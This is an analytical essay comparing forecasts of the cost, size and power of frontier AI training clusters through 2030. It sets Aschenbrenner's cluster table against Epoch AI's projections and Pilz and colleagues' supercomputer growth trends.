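Cost per gigawatt could fall if chips became cheaper without becoming more efficient, for example if Nvidia cut its profit margin. Aschenbrenner mentioned lower margins as a possibility, but buyers would still have to pay for the buildings, servers and network even if the chips were free. Buyers have gained mostly from new generations of chips that deliver more computing speed both per dollar and per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their power doubled every 13, so their efficiency improved by about a third each year.

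His own text contained a hint of this. As an example of a cluster for 2026, he cited rumours of a site in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100e and 1 GW of power, which is only about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. The estimates for real sites also show a decline:

| Site | IT power per H100e | Capital cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (H100, H200 and B200 chips) | 1.23 kW | $46,700 |
| Colossus 2 (B200 and B300 chips) | 0.85 kW | $32,200 |

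Cost and power are both 31% lower at the newer site than at the older one, so both sites cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This does not prove that the cost per gigawatt is constant, because Epoch AI applies the same figure to every site. The nearly equal price per watt of the H100 and its successor is better evidence.

Aschenbrenner kept the 100 GW figure because he thought gains in FLOP per watt would be limited once designers had finished specializing chips for AI. If there were an unexpected breakthrough, he thought companies would use the same power for more computation. That is plausible, but the cluster would then be larger than 100 million H100e, and at Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, 100 GW would cost about $3 trillion.

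The other way to make the table consistent is to keep the 100 million H100e and lower the power. The best available guide to prices late in the decade is the Stargate site that OpenAI plans to use in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, from September 2026, projects 5.1 million H100e there in the last quarter of 2028. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the cost at about $60 billion, or about $11,800 per H100e. At that price, 100 million H100e would cost about $1.2 trillion.

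At $38 billion per gigawatt, the New Mexico site would have about 1.6 GW of IT power. A cluster 20 times its size would need about 31 GW, or 37 to 47 GW with cooling and other losses. A trillion dollars is therefore a reasonable price for 100 million H100e at the end of the decade, though Aschenbrenner's reasoning was loose. His power figure of 100 GW is two to three times too high for the same cluster.

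### The 2024 and 2026 rows

The industry reached the cluster size in the 2024 row on time. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 1 became the first site with 100,000 H100 equivalents on 2 September 2024, almost exactly two years after Aschenbrenner's starting date. At the prices in the 100,000-H100 example, Colossus 1 cost about $6 billion, which fits his estimate of "billions", but its chips needed about 145 MW of IT power, more than his figure of 100 MW.

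The growth rate in "Situational Awareness" implies about 316,000 H100e for mid-2025, which falls halfway between two rows of its table. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 on 23 June 2025. But the largest training runs that companies had acknowledged by then used about 100,000 to 150,000 chips on a single network, a third to a half of what the table implies. At the paper's growth rate, a threefold gap equals about one year of growth.

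In August 2026, four years after the starting date, Colossus 2 was very close to the 2026 row:

| | Aschenbrenner, about 2026 | Colossus 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100e | 1 million | 1.11 million |
| Cost | tens of billions | $35.8 billion |
| Power | 1 GW | 0.95 GW of IT power, about 1.1 to 1.4 GW in total |

The match in H100e is the most informative, because the cost range, "tens of billions", covers anything from $10 billion to $100 billion and almost any large site would have fallen within it. The power also matches, but partly by luck, because one kilowatt per H100e was too low for the H100s of 2024, is about right for the chips of 2026 and will probably be too high for those of 2028.

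Estimates of the site's size vary. Epoch AI's overview of trends gave Colossus 2 1.5 million H100e in November 2026. Its owner's figures fall between the two estimates. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, said in September that 550,000 Blackwell chips were already running there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. That is about 1.4 million H100e, at 2.5 H100e per chip. By power, New Carlisle is now the largest site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 MW of IT power in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW.

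These figures are for sites, whereas Aschenbrenner's table is about training clusters. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner, even if no network connects them. Companies may also use these sites to run finished models as well as to train new ones. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. Musk rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic to run models because its mixture of older and newer chips made it inefficient for training SpaceXAI's model, Grok. The largest cluster that one developer can use for one training run may therefore be well below a million H100e, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

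Distance could also matter less than the table implies. Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that a key uncertainty was whether developers could spread a training run over as many as 100 locations, which would make the power much easier to find. If they can, the size of the largest site would be a poor guide to the size of the largest run, and a trillion-dollar cluster could consist of 100 sites of $10 billion each.

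*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the whole essay with evidence to 21 May 2026, found that most of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of its political predictions were not. It did not check the cluster table row by row. It also noted a conflict of interest, because Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund and his case for trillion-dollar clusters favours the largest cloud companies.

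### The 2028 and 2030 rows

The sites now under construction are smaller and much cheaper than the cluster in the 2028 row. Aschenbrenner's path requires 10 million H100e by about August 2028. Epoch AI projects 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in January 2028 and 5.1 million for the New Mexico site at the end of that year. Starting from Colossus 2 in August 2026, the largest site's capacity would double about once a year, compared with every seven months since 2024.

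The gap is wider in dollars and power. At about $60 billion, the New Mexico site would still match the "tens of billions" in the 2026 row, and its IT power of about 1.6 GW would be a sixth of the 10 GW in the 2028 row. A larger project could still appear, but time is short, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. One planned project, Stratos in Utah, would use 9 GW if completed, but its backers intend to start with 1.5 GW, and Kiplinger reports that local opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start.

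Known plans for 2030 are far smaller than the cluster in Aschenbrenner's table. The largest site in Kiplinger's ranking for that year, in New Mexico, is expected to have 5.1 million H100e, about a twentieth of Aschenbrenner's 100 million. The top five sites total 22 million. Companies could still begin larger sites in 2027 or 2028 and open them by 2030, so these plans are a lower limit on what they will build. Musk has the most ambitious public target, 50 million H100e at SpaceXAI by 2030. He would need twice that much compute, all in one cluster, to match Aschenbrenner's last row.

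## Epoch AI's 2030 training run, sized from a computation target

Epoch AI projected how many FLOP the largest training run of 2030 would use, then estimated how many chips could perform them in a few months and what those chips would cost. Aschenbrenner instead started from a cluster and multiplied its size. A price derived from a FLOP target depends on how long the run lasts and how much of the chips' peak speed it achieves, and Aschenbrenner's table leaves out both.

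### 2 × 10^29 FLOP for $200 billion

The target comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether power, chips, data or communication delays would stop training runs from growing about four times a year. They began with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and applied six years of growth at 4.1 times a year:

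3.8 × 10^25 × 4.1^6 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

The run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible by 2030 and that power was the constraint most likely to limit it first.

The price is in a footnote. A run of this size would need 30 million H100e for three months at 40% compute utilization, and the hardware would cost around $200 billion, or roughly half that if the run lasted twice as long. Epoch AI assumed that chips would get 44% faster a year and 10% more expensive. It gave no starting price in the footnote, but the $30,000 per H100 that it used elsewhere in the report reproduces the result:

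| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed the run must achieve | 2 × 10^29 FLOP ÷ 7.9 million seconds | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Peak speed of the cluster | 2.5 × 10^22 ÷ 0.4 | 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| H100e | 6.3 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^15) | 32 million, or about 30 million |
| Cost at 2024 prices | 30 million × $30,000 | $900 billion |
| Yearly gain in speed per dollar | 1.44 ÷ 1.10 | 1.31 times |
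| Cost after 5.6 years | $900 billion ÷ 1.31^5.6 | $200 billion |

Counting 5.6 years from August 2024 leads to early 2030, and the price per H100e falls to about $6,700.

The growth rate of FLOP per dollar is the least settled part of this calculation. To estimate the future cost of power in the same report, Epoch AI assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every two years, an eightfold gain by 2030. With that gain, the 30 million H100e would cost about $110 billion. Epoch AI later measured growth of 45% a year for 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and that rate gives almost the same figure.

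However, $200 billion would cover only part of the cost of a complete site. In the 100,000-H100 example, the full capital cost was $60,000 per H100, twice the $30,000 that Epoch AI started from. If servers, networks and buildings became cheaper as quickly as chips, the complete cluster would cost about $400 billion, excluding power plants. Epoch AI estimated that building gas plants and buying their electricity for a run would add up to 20% to the price of H100s in 2024, and 40% to the price of chips in 2030. The share rises because chips gain speed per dollar faster than speed per watt, so each dollar's worth of chips needs more power.

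The $200 billion price also conflicts with Epoch AI's power estimate of 6 GW, which assumed a run of about seven months, three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 each H100e would draw about a quarter of the H100's 1,700 watts, including cooling. At that rate, the three-month cluster of 30 million H100e would need about 13 GW. Epoch AI thought single campuses would reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and its best guess for one company's run across several sites was 8 GW. A six-month run on 16 million H100e would stay below that, at about 7 GW. Its chips would cost around $100 billion, which fits the rest of the report better than $200 billion does.

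### The 2025 report's two trends

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, uses a target of 10^29 FLOP for a training run by 2030. At the growth rate in the 2024 report, the two reports' targets are six months apart. The cluster again costs $200 billion, though the accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives the cost as "over $100B".

Here the $200 billion price does not follow from the compute target. The target extends the growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. The price appears to extend a different trend, the 1.9-fold yearly growth in the hardware cost of leading clusters that Pilz and colleagues measured. Epoch AI gave no chip count, run length or utilization that would connect the target to the price.

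The 10^29 FLOP and $200 billion figures are compatible only for certain run lengths. At 40% utilization and 8-bit speed, performing 10^29 FLOP in 100 days takes about 14 million H100e. At $200 billion, each would cost $14,000, double the 2024 report's price. A two-month run would need 24 million H100e at about $8,400 each, much closer to the report's price. Epoch AI reported that the length of frontier training runs had recently stabilized at two months.

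Epoch AI has since published more data on chip sales and data centers, but none of the ten items dated April to November 2026 on its *AI scaling* page revises either report.

### From 2 × 10^29 FLOP to a number of chips

At the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization would need:

2 × 10^29 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 58 million H100e

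A run of 16 months has 42 million seconds and needs about 12 million. Halving the utilization to 20% doubles both figures. Epoch AI reached only about 30 million for three months because it assumed 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 is twice as fast. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers therefore changes the result as much as doubling the utilization does:

| Length of run | 8-bit, 40% utilization | 16-bit at 40%, or 8-bit at 20% | 16-bit, 20% utilization |
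|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 million H100e | 95 million | 190 million |
| 100 days | 29 million | 58 million | 116 million |
| 6 months | 16 million | 32 million | 63 million |
| 9 months | 11 million | 21 million | 42 million |
| 16 months | 6 million | 12 million | 24 million |

At $6,700 per H100e, the smallest cluster in the table would cost $40 billion and the largest $1.3 trillion, though both would perform the same computation with the same type of chip.

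The 8-bit columns are the better guide, since most frontier runs probably use 8-bit numbers by now. Training with 4-bit numbers could halve the cluster's size again on chips that support it, but Epoch AI left this out because researchers had shown it to work only in limited settings.

The length of the run affects run cost much less than capital cost. By the lost-value method, three months on $200 billion of hardware costs about $16 billion (200 × 0.25 × 0.32). Six months on $100 billion of hardware costs the same because it uses the same number of chip-hours. This agrees with Epoch AI's 2025 report, which put the amortized cost of developing a single model in the billions of dollars and the cost of the hardware in the hundreds of billions. The $16 billion is also close to the $15 billion that Cottier and colleagues' trend gives for the most expensive run at the start of 2030.

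### Why chips reach only about 40% of their peak

The 40% is an assumption, but it can be checked against Llama 3.1 405B, for which Epoch AI listed the computation, cluster and duration. At 16-bit speed, 16,000 H100s running for 72 days could have performed 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The run used 3.8 × 10^25, or 38% of that. For GPT-4, the outside estimates of 25,000 A100s and about 100 days imply roughly 30%, though both estimates are partly guesswork. These percentages cover the whole run, including any time the cluster was idle.

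Part of the loss happens inside each chip. An H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but it can read only about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. To run at full speed, it must perform nearly 700 operations for every byte it reads. Large matrix multiplications come closer to this ratio than small ones because they reuse each number more times. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the operations per second but also halves the bytes per number, so it need not make the imbalance worse.

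Chips also spend time waiting for one another, because developers divide a large model among many chips that must exchange results before starting the next step. Epoch AI estimated that a multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds to start and finish, and that exchanging the result among the eight chips of a server takes at least another 9.2 microseconds. In a very large cluster, where chips in 16 servers exchange results, the total rises to about 50 microseconds. Dividing a model among more chips reduces each chip's part of the work but not the minimum delay, so utilization tends to fall with scale. Epoch AI expected these delays to allow runs of up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 15 times its target.

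Failures disrupt training more as clusters grow. When a chip, cable or server fails, the run usually has to return to the last saved copy of the model. Suppose each chip causes one interruption every five years. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then stop about nine times a day, and a cluster of a million chips about 550 times, or once every two and a half minutes. Engineers can save copies more often and keep spare servers ready, but the spares add to the capital cost.

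Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from scores on its attempts, is a newer reason for low utilization. Epoch AI estimated that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the model generated trillions of tokens (fragments of words) while attempting human-written problems that totaled tens of millions of tokens. Chips that generate text often spend much of their time reading the model from memory, because the model produces its answer one token at a time. Some chips may also sit idle while other computers check the answers.

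Low utilization in one part of a run can greatly increase the size of the cluster needed, since the slow part takes up most of the time. If a developer performed half of a run's FLOP at 40% utilization and half at 10%, the average would be 16%, and the cluster would have to be 2.5 times as large as at 40% throughout to finish on schedule. The 10% is only an example, but the equal split is realistic. Epoch AI cited reports that developers might soon use as much computation on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, as on the initial training on text.

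Newer chips may reduce this penalty. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing speed had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of peak speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Reinforcement learning that resembles running agents would need a smaller cluster than an estimate based on fixed utilization suggests.

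### How long a run can last

The ten largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year between 2019 and 2025, according to the trend that Pilz and colleagues used. At that rate, a three-month run in 2025 would become a 16-month run in 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI used a slower rate of 1.2 times a year, based on notable models since 2010, which would lengthen the same run to about seven and a half months. It assumed that runs in 2030 would last two to nine months, and thought they would probably not exceed six unless progress in chips or algorithms slowed.

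The main argument against very long runs is that a later one can overtake them. Consider a developer who wants to finish a model on a fixed date, T years away. Starting now on a cluster of speed S yields S × T of computation. If the speed of available clusters grows by a factor g each year, waiting w years yields:

S × g^w × (T − w)

If cluster speed grows by a factor of g each year, starting a run slightly later increases the computation done by a fixed end date whenever the run is longer than 1 / ln(g) years, or 1.44 times the doubling period. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, the longest sensible run is about ten months. At one doubling a year, the pace that known plans suggest through 2028, the limit is about 17 months.

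Better algorithms also shorten the longest sensible training run, because a run that starts later can use them. Epoch AI's estimates of that length include algorithmic progress and growing budgets as well as better hardware. If these gains together doubled the value of a day's computing every six months, a run longer than nine months would achieve less than one that started later and finished at the same time. Developers can avoid some of this loss by adding chips during a run, but they cannot easily change the design of a half-trained model. A 16-month run in 2030 therefore looks unlikely unless progress slows, and six to nine months is a more plausible upper end.

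Another Epoch AI analysis of power demand projects that run lengths will grow more slowly while training compute keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year. Cluster speed would then have to grow faster to make up the difference. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year and runs lengthen 1.4 times a year, cluster speed has to grow only 2.9 times a year. If run length instead stays constant, the cluster required after five years, and its price, would be 5.4 times larger.

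Developers had plenty of spare capacity in August 2026. Growth of 4.1 times a year from Llama 3.1 would put the largest run at about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by then, which about 107,000 H100e could complete in 100 days. Colossus 2 had ten times as many. But training runs have been growing faster than the clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computation in frontier runs grew 4.8 times a year, compared with 3.2 times for runs with a fixed length of one year. The trends meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, growth in training compute would slow to the pace of the clusters. The estimate assumes that runs keep getting longer until they reach a year, then abruptly stop lengthening. A lower limit would make the slowdown start earlier.

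### One run on several sites

No known site would be large enough to complete Epoch AI's 2030 run within the limits above. The planned New Mexico site, with 5.1 million H100e, would need about 19 months to perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP at 40% utilization. Epoch AI expected this problem in 2024, and its solution was to spread the run across several sites.

A training run can be split across sites because chips can work on different data at the same time. Each site processes part of a batch of data with its own copy of the model, and the sites then combine their results into one model update before the next batch. Within a site, chips may have to exchange results at every layer of the model, but the sites need to communicate only once per batch. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in multiple data centers, although it did not say how far apart they were.

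Epoch AI tested the idea on a hypothetical 11,000-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable connecting the main data center regions of the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around it, and each update needs two trips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions of 20 tokens of data per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and 60 million tokens per batch, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters, so each update would be very large. The run would need 14 million updates, or one every 0.6 seconds over 100 days.

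Epoch AI expected connections between sites to carry 4 to 20 petabits (10^15 bits) a second by 2030. At those speeds, exchanging an update would take 0.14 to 0.27 seconds, including 0.11 seconds of travel. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, they would lose roughly a quarter to two-fifths of their time, and the developer would need many more chips. In a six-month run, the loss would be an eighth to a quarter. Shorter distances, larger batches, and methods that let chips keep computing while an update travels would all reduce the loss.

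The cables would cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI cited MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic that carries 200 terabits a second over 6,000 kilometers and cost $165 million. At that price, an 11,000-kilometer ring with the speeds above would cost $6 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI warned that undersea prices may be a poor guide to the cost of cables on land.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since separate sites can generate attempts and send back only the text and scores. Epoch AI expected this to favor training across several sites, but noted that a developer trying to protect its model from theft would have fewer buildings to secure if it kept the run in one place.

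Pilz and colleagues count a system as one AI supercomputer only if it stands on a contiguous campus, and Epoch AI's site data use a similar rule. In a training run across several sites, however, all the sites work as one machine, at least while the run lasts. The cluster that Epoch AI priced at $200 billion includes every chip the run needs, wherever it is.

Four sites the size of the one in New Mexico would together have about 20 million H100e. At 40% utilization, they could finish 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a little under five months, not counting any loss from communication between sites. They would cost about $60 billion each, or $240 billion in total, including the buildings. They count as one $240 billion cluster if a cluster is all the hardware used for a training run, or as four $60 billion clusters if each campus is counted separately.

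## The $200 billion supercomputer of 2030, extrapolated from 500 systems

The $200 billion price in Epoch AI's 2025 report matches a forecast that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025. They estimated what the largest AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025 had cost, measured how fast that cost rose, and extended the growth to June 2030, without considering how much computation a future model would need. The forecast therefore depends on the price of one machine, xAI's Colossus in March 2025, and on one growth multiplier.

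### From 825 entries to 57 systems

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus, with chips suited to training large AI models, that had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such system when it opened. To find these systems, they ran Google searches for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract system names and chip counts from over 20,000 websites, then checked the candidates by hand. They also added systems from other lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers.

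The search produced 825 entries. Removing planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful cases left 470, of which 389 had opened since the start of 2019. The growth rates come from only 57 of these, the systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they opened.

Few owners publish what they paid. Where Pilz and colleagues found no public figure, they calculated the cost of the hardware from the number of chips:

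Hardware cost = chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

Multiplying by 1.64 adds the cost of the rest of the server, and multiplying by 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers. Both factors are adapted from Cottier and colleagues. The 0.85 is a 15% discount for large buyers. Colossus had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the similar H200. At $25,000 per chip, the formula gives $8.6 billion. The published $7 billion corresponds to about $20,400 per chip.

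The power estimate multiplies the chips' maximum draw by 2.03 to cover other computing equipment, then by the ratio of site power to IT power, estimated at 1.10 for 2025. For Colossus, with 200,000 chips at 700 watts each, the result is 313 megawatts, rounded to 300.

### Seven growth rates

Pilz and colleagues fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each quantity. They also repeated the exercise for leading systems that companies own:

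| Quantity | Growth per year, top-ten systems (90% interval) | Growth per year, leading company systems (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) |
| Speed per dollar | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 1.33 (1.28–1.39) |
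| Power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 2.16 (1.98–2.35) |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 1.27 (1.23–1.31) |

The speed of the top-ten systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year because owners bought 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Hardware cost per chip rose by about 20% a year after inflation, but speed per chip rose by 60%, so buyers still got more speed for each dollar.

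### From $7 billion to $200 billion

To forecast, Pilz and colleagues took the Colossus of March 2025 and multiplied each of its figures by the growth rate for the top-ten systems:

| Date | H100e (16-bit) | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
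| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The rows fit five years of growth, although March 2025 to June 2030 is five and a quarter years. At 1.92 times a year, the price reaches $183 billion after five years and $215 billion after 5.25, both of which round to $200 billion.

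A 2030 chip would cost about $87,000, including its share of the servers and network, compared with $35,000 in 2025, and would be about ten times as fast. Hardware cost per H100e would fall from $35,000 to between $9,000 and $10,000. Aschenbrenner's table also ends at $10,000 per H100e, but his figure includes the building and is for a cluster five times as large.

The two forecasts differ more on power. Hardware for Colossus cost about $23 billion per gigawatt of site power, and hardware for the 2030 system would cost $22 billion per gigawatt. The figure changes little because cost and power both roughly double every year. In Aschenbrenner's table, it falls by four-fifths.

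A cluster of this size would be large enough for the training run in Epoch AI's 2025 report. At 40% utilization and 8-bit precision, 20 million H100e could perform about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, and the report's target was 10^29.

### The building and the power supply

The $200 billion excludes the data center. Pilz and colleagues assume a data center costs $10 billion per gigawatt, which adds $90 billion for 9 GW. They also cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which would raise the added cost to $105 billion.

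Neither sum includes power plants. At Aschenbrenner's price for gas-fired plants, under $1,000 per kilowatt, 9 GW of generation would add at most $9 billion, bringing the whole project to about $300 billion. All these figures are in roughly January 2025 dollars. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the total would be about $340 billion in 2030 dollars.

### Computing speed per watt

The size of the building and the power plant depends on how efficient the chips become. Pilz and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain of 1.34 times a year by dividing each system's peak 16-bit speed by its site power. Most of the gain came when owners moved to a new generation of chips, from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 and then to the H100. Better cooling and power conversion contributed little. By their estimate, the ratio of site power to IT power at AI data centers fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which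 cut the site power needed for the same IT load by about a tenth.

Other measurements of efficiency growth are similar. The most efficient traditional supercomputers improved by 31% a year between 2013 and 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives roughly 40% a year for AI hardware. Company-owned systems improved more slowly, by 27% a year, possibly because they had fewer older, less efficient machines to improve on.

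The forecast of 9 GW for 20 million H100e implies that energy efficiency improves by only about 1.27 times a year, because Pilz and colleagues extrapolated power separately from speed and rounded both. Starting from Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, a gain of 1.34 times a year would bring the power down to about 6.5 GW, and a gain of 1.4 times would bring it down to about 5 GW. The facility would then cost $50 billion to $65 billion instead of $90 billion, which would reduce the combined cost of hardware and facility by 9% to 14%. Errors in the efficiency trend therefore matter much less for the price than errors in the cost trend.

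The New Mexico site gives a partial check. Epoch AI projects 1,750 MW of IT power there in 2028, which would be 2.1 to 2.5 GW of site power at its usual ratios of site to IT power, 1.2 to 1.4. Divided among 5.1 million H100e, that is 0.41 to 0.48 kilowatts each. To reach that level from 1.5 kilowatts in March 2025, power per H100e would have to fall by a factor of about 1.36 to 1.41 a year. The check is partly circular, because Epoch AI usually infers the number of H100e at a site from its power and the efficiency of the chips it expects there.

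### What compounding does to the $7 billion

If the true multiplier were 10% higher, the price in 2030 would be 65% higher (1.1^5.25 = 1.65). The prices below compound Colossus's $7 billion over 5.25 years:

| Growth multiplier | Basis | Hardware cost in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | low end of the interval, top-ten systems | $150 billion |
| 1.9 | central estimate, top-ten systems | $200 billion |
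| 2.06 | company systems, ranked by 16-bit speed | $310 billion |
| 2.1 | high end of the interval, top-ten systems | $340 billion |
| 2.39 | company systems, ranked by 8-bit speed | $680 billion |
| 2.5 | Cottier and colleagues' trend in hardware purchases | $860 billion |
| 2.57 | growth needed for a trillion | $1 trillion |

Growth at the top of the 1.8 to 2.1 interval gives a 2030 price more than twice as high as growth at the bottom. The interval also reflects only uncertainty about past growth, not the possibility that growth will change.

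The company growth rate is the better guide to the largest system of 2030. Governments owned the fastest machines of 2019, but El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the largest public system that Pilz and colleagues found, cost $600 million and has 22% of the speed of Colossus. The speed of leading public systems grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for company systems. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that company growth rates would have given a higher forecast. If hardware cost grew at the company rate of 2.06 times a year, the 2030 system's hardware would cost about $310 billion, excluding the facility.

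The rate of 2.39 is less reliable. Its interval runs from 2.09 to 2.73, which implies a cost of $340 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2030, and its data begin only in July 2021, when 50 systems in the dataset supported 8-bit numbers. When company systems are ranked by their highest speed in any format, the cost grows 2.05 times a year, almost the same as with the 16-bit ranking.

Company ownership also explains part of the gap between this study and the earlier one by Cottier and colleagues, who found that run costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to longer runs and the growing cost of research staff. Longer runs are a sound reason, but staff costs are not, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy. Neither reason explains why Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of buying the hardware grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Their sample was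 the machines used to train the largest AI models, nearly all of which were trained by companies, so it is closer to this study's company-owned systems.

### Weak points in the starting price and the data

Any error in the starting price changes the 2030 price by the same factor. Pilz and colleagues estimate that a system's true hardware cost is within a factor of about 3 of their figure in 90% of cases. For Colossus that would mean roughly $2 billion to $22 billion, or $65 billion to $640 billion in 2030 if the cost grows 1.9 times a year. This range is probably too wide for Colossus itself, since its chips are a common type and their number is public. Replacing the implied $20,400 per chip with $25,000 raises the 2030 price to about $250 billion.

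The price also depends on when the forecast starts. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading system in June 2024 was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s, which cost about $900 million. Growth of 1.9 times a year from there gives only $42 billion in June 2030. Colossus, nine months after the June 2024 starting point, was about eight times as expensive as the Meta cluster. The cost of the leading system rises in jumps, and a forecast that starts just after a large jump assumes that growth continues from the new level without a pause.

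The cost of the record system grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year, from $200 million for Summit in January 2019 to $7 billion for Colossus. This is slightly slower than the rate from the regression on the top ten. The researchers started in 2019 because their data for 2017 and 2018 were too sparse, but they found several large systems from those years that were well above the later trend. Including those systems would probably have lowered the growth rates.

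The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the computing speed of all AI supercomputers. Coverage ranges from 43% of Meta's chips to about 5% of Google's H100s and none of Amazon's or Apple's. The dataset also includes less than 4% of Google's own TPU chips. The missing systems would have had little effect on the growth rate if coverage had stayed constant, but companies do not publish their largest systems at a constant rate, and one new entry can change the record.

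For example, Epoch AI later estimated that Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e by August 2024, more than three times as many as Meta's cluster had two months earlier. At Colossus's cost per H100e, the Papillion hardware would have cost $2.8 billion. Extrapolating from that cost at 1.9 times a year gives about $120 billion for June 2030, between the $42 billion and $200 billion from the other two starting points.

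### The record since August 2024

The seven-month doubling time for the largest site's computing capacity, equivalent to growth of 3.3 times a year, comes from a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch AI fitted this rate to ten estimates of the record, which passed between Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the opening dates within three months. To test the effect of these errors, Epoch AI randomly altered the data 1,000 times and recalculated the growth rate, which ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

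Much of the difference between this growth rate of 3.3 times a year and the 2.5 times for the top-ten systems comes from what each study counts. Epoch AI measured 8-bit speed at company-owned sites. For company systems, Pilz and colleagues had already found growth of 3.17 times a year at 8 bits and 3.00 times at the highest speed in any format. Epoch AI's newer rate is only slightly higher, and is well within their intervals or close to them.

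Forecasts from the two growth rates stayed close for the first year and then separated. Below, the rate of 2.54 starts from Colossus's 200,000 H100e in March 2025, and the rate of 3.3 follows Epoch AI's fitted line:

| Date | Largest site, by Epoch AI's estimates | H100e | At 2.54 times a year | At 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 270,000 | 260,000 |
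| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 430,000 | 480,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 640,000 | 790,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 890,000 |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion (planned) | 3.7 million | 2.8 million | 5.3 million |
| late 2028 | Stargate New Mexico (planned) | 5.1 million | 6.3 million | 15 million |

Colossus 2 put the record well above both lines. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, when a data center at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Hyperion should bring the record back toward the trend, though Hyperion would be about 30% below the fitted line. By the end of 2028, the known plans are a third of what a seven-month doubling requires and somewhat below what the slower rate requires.

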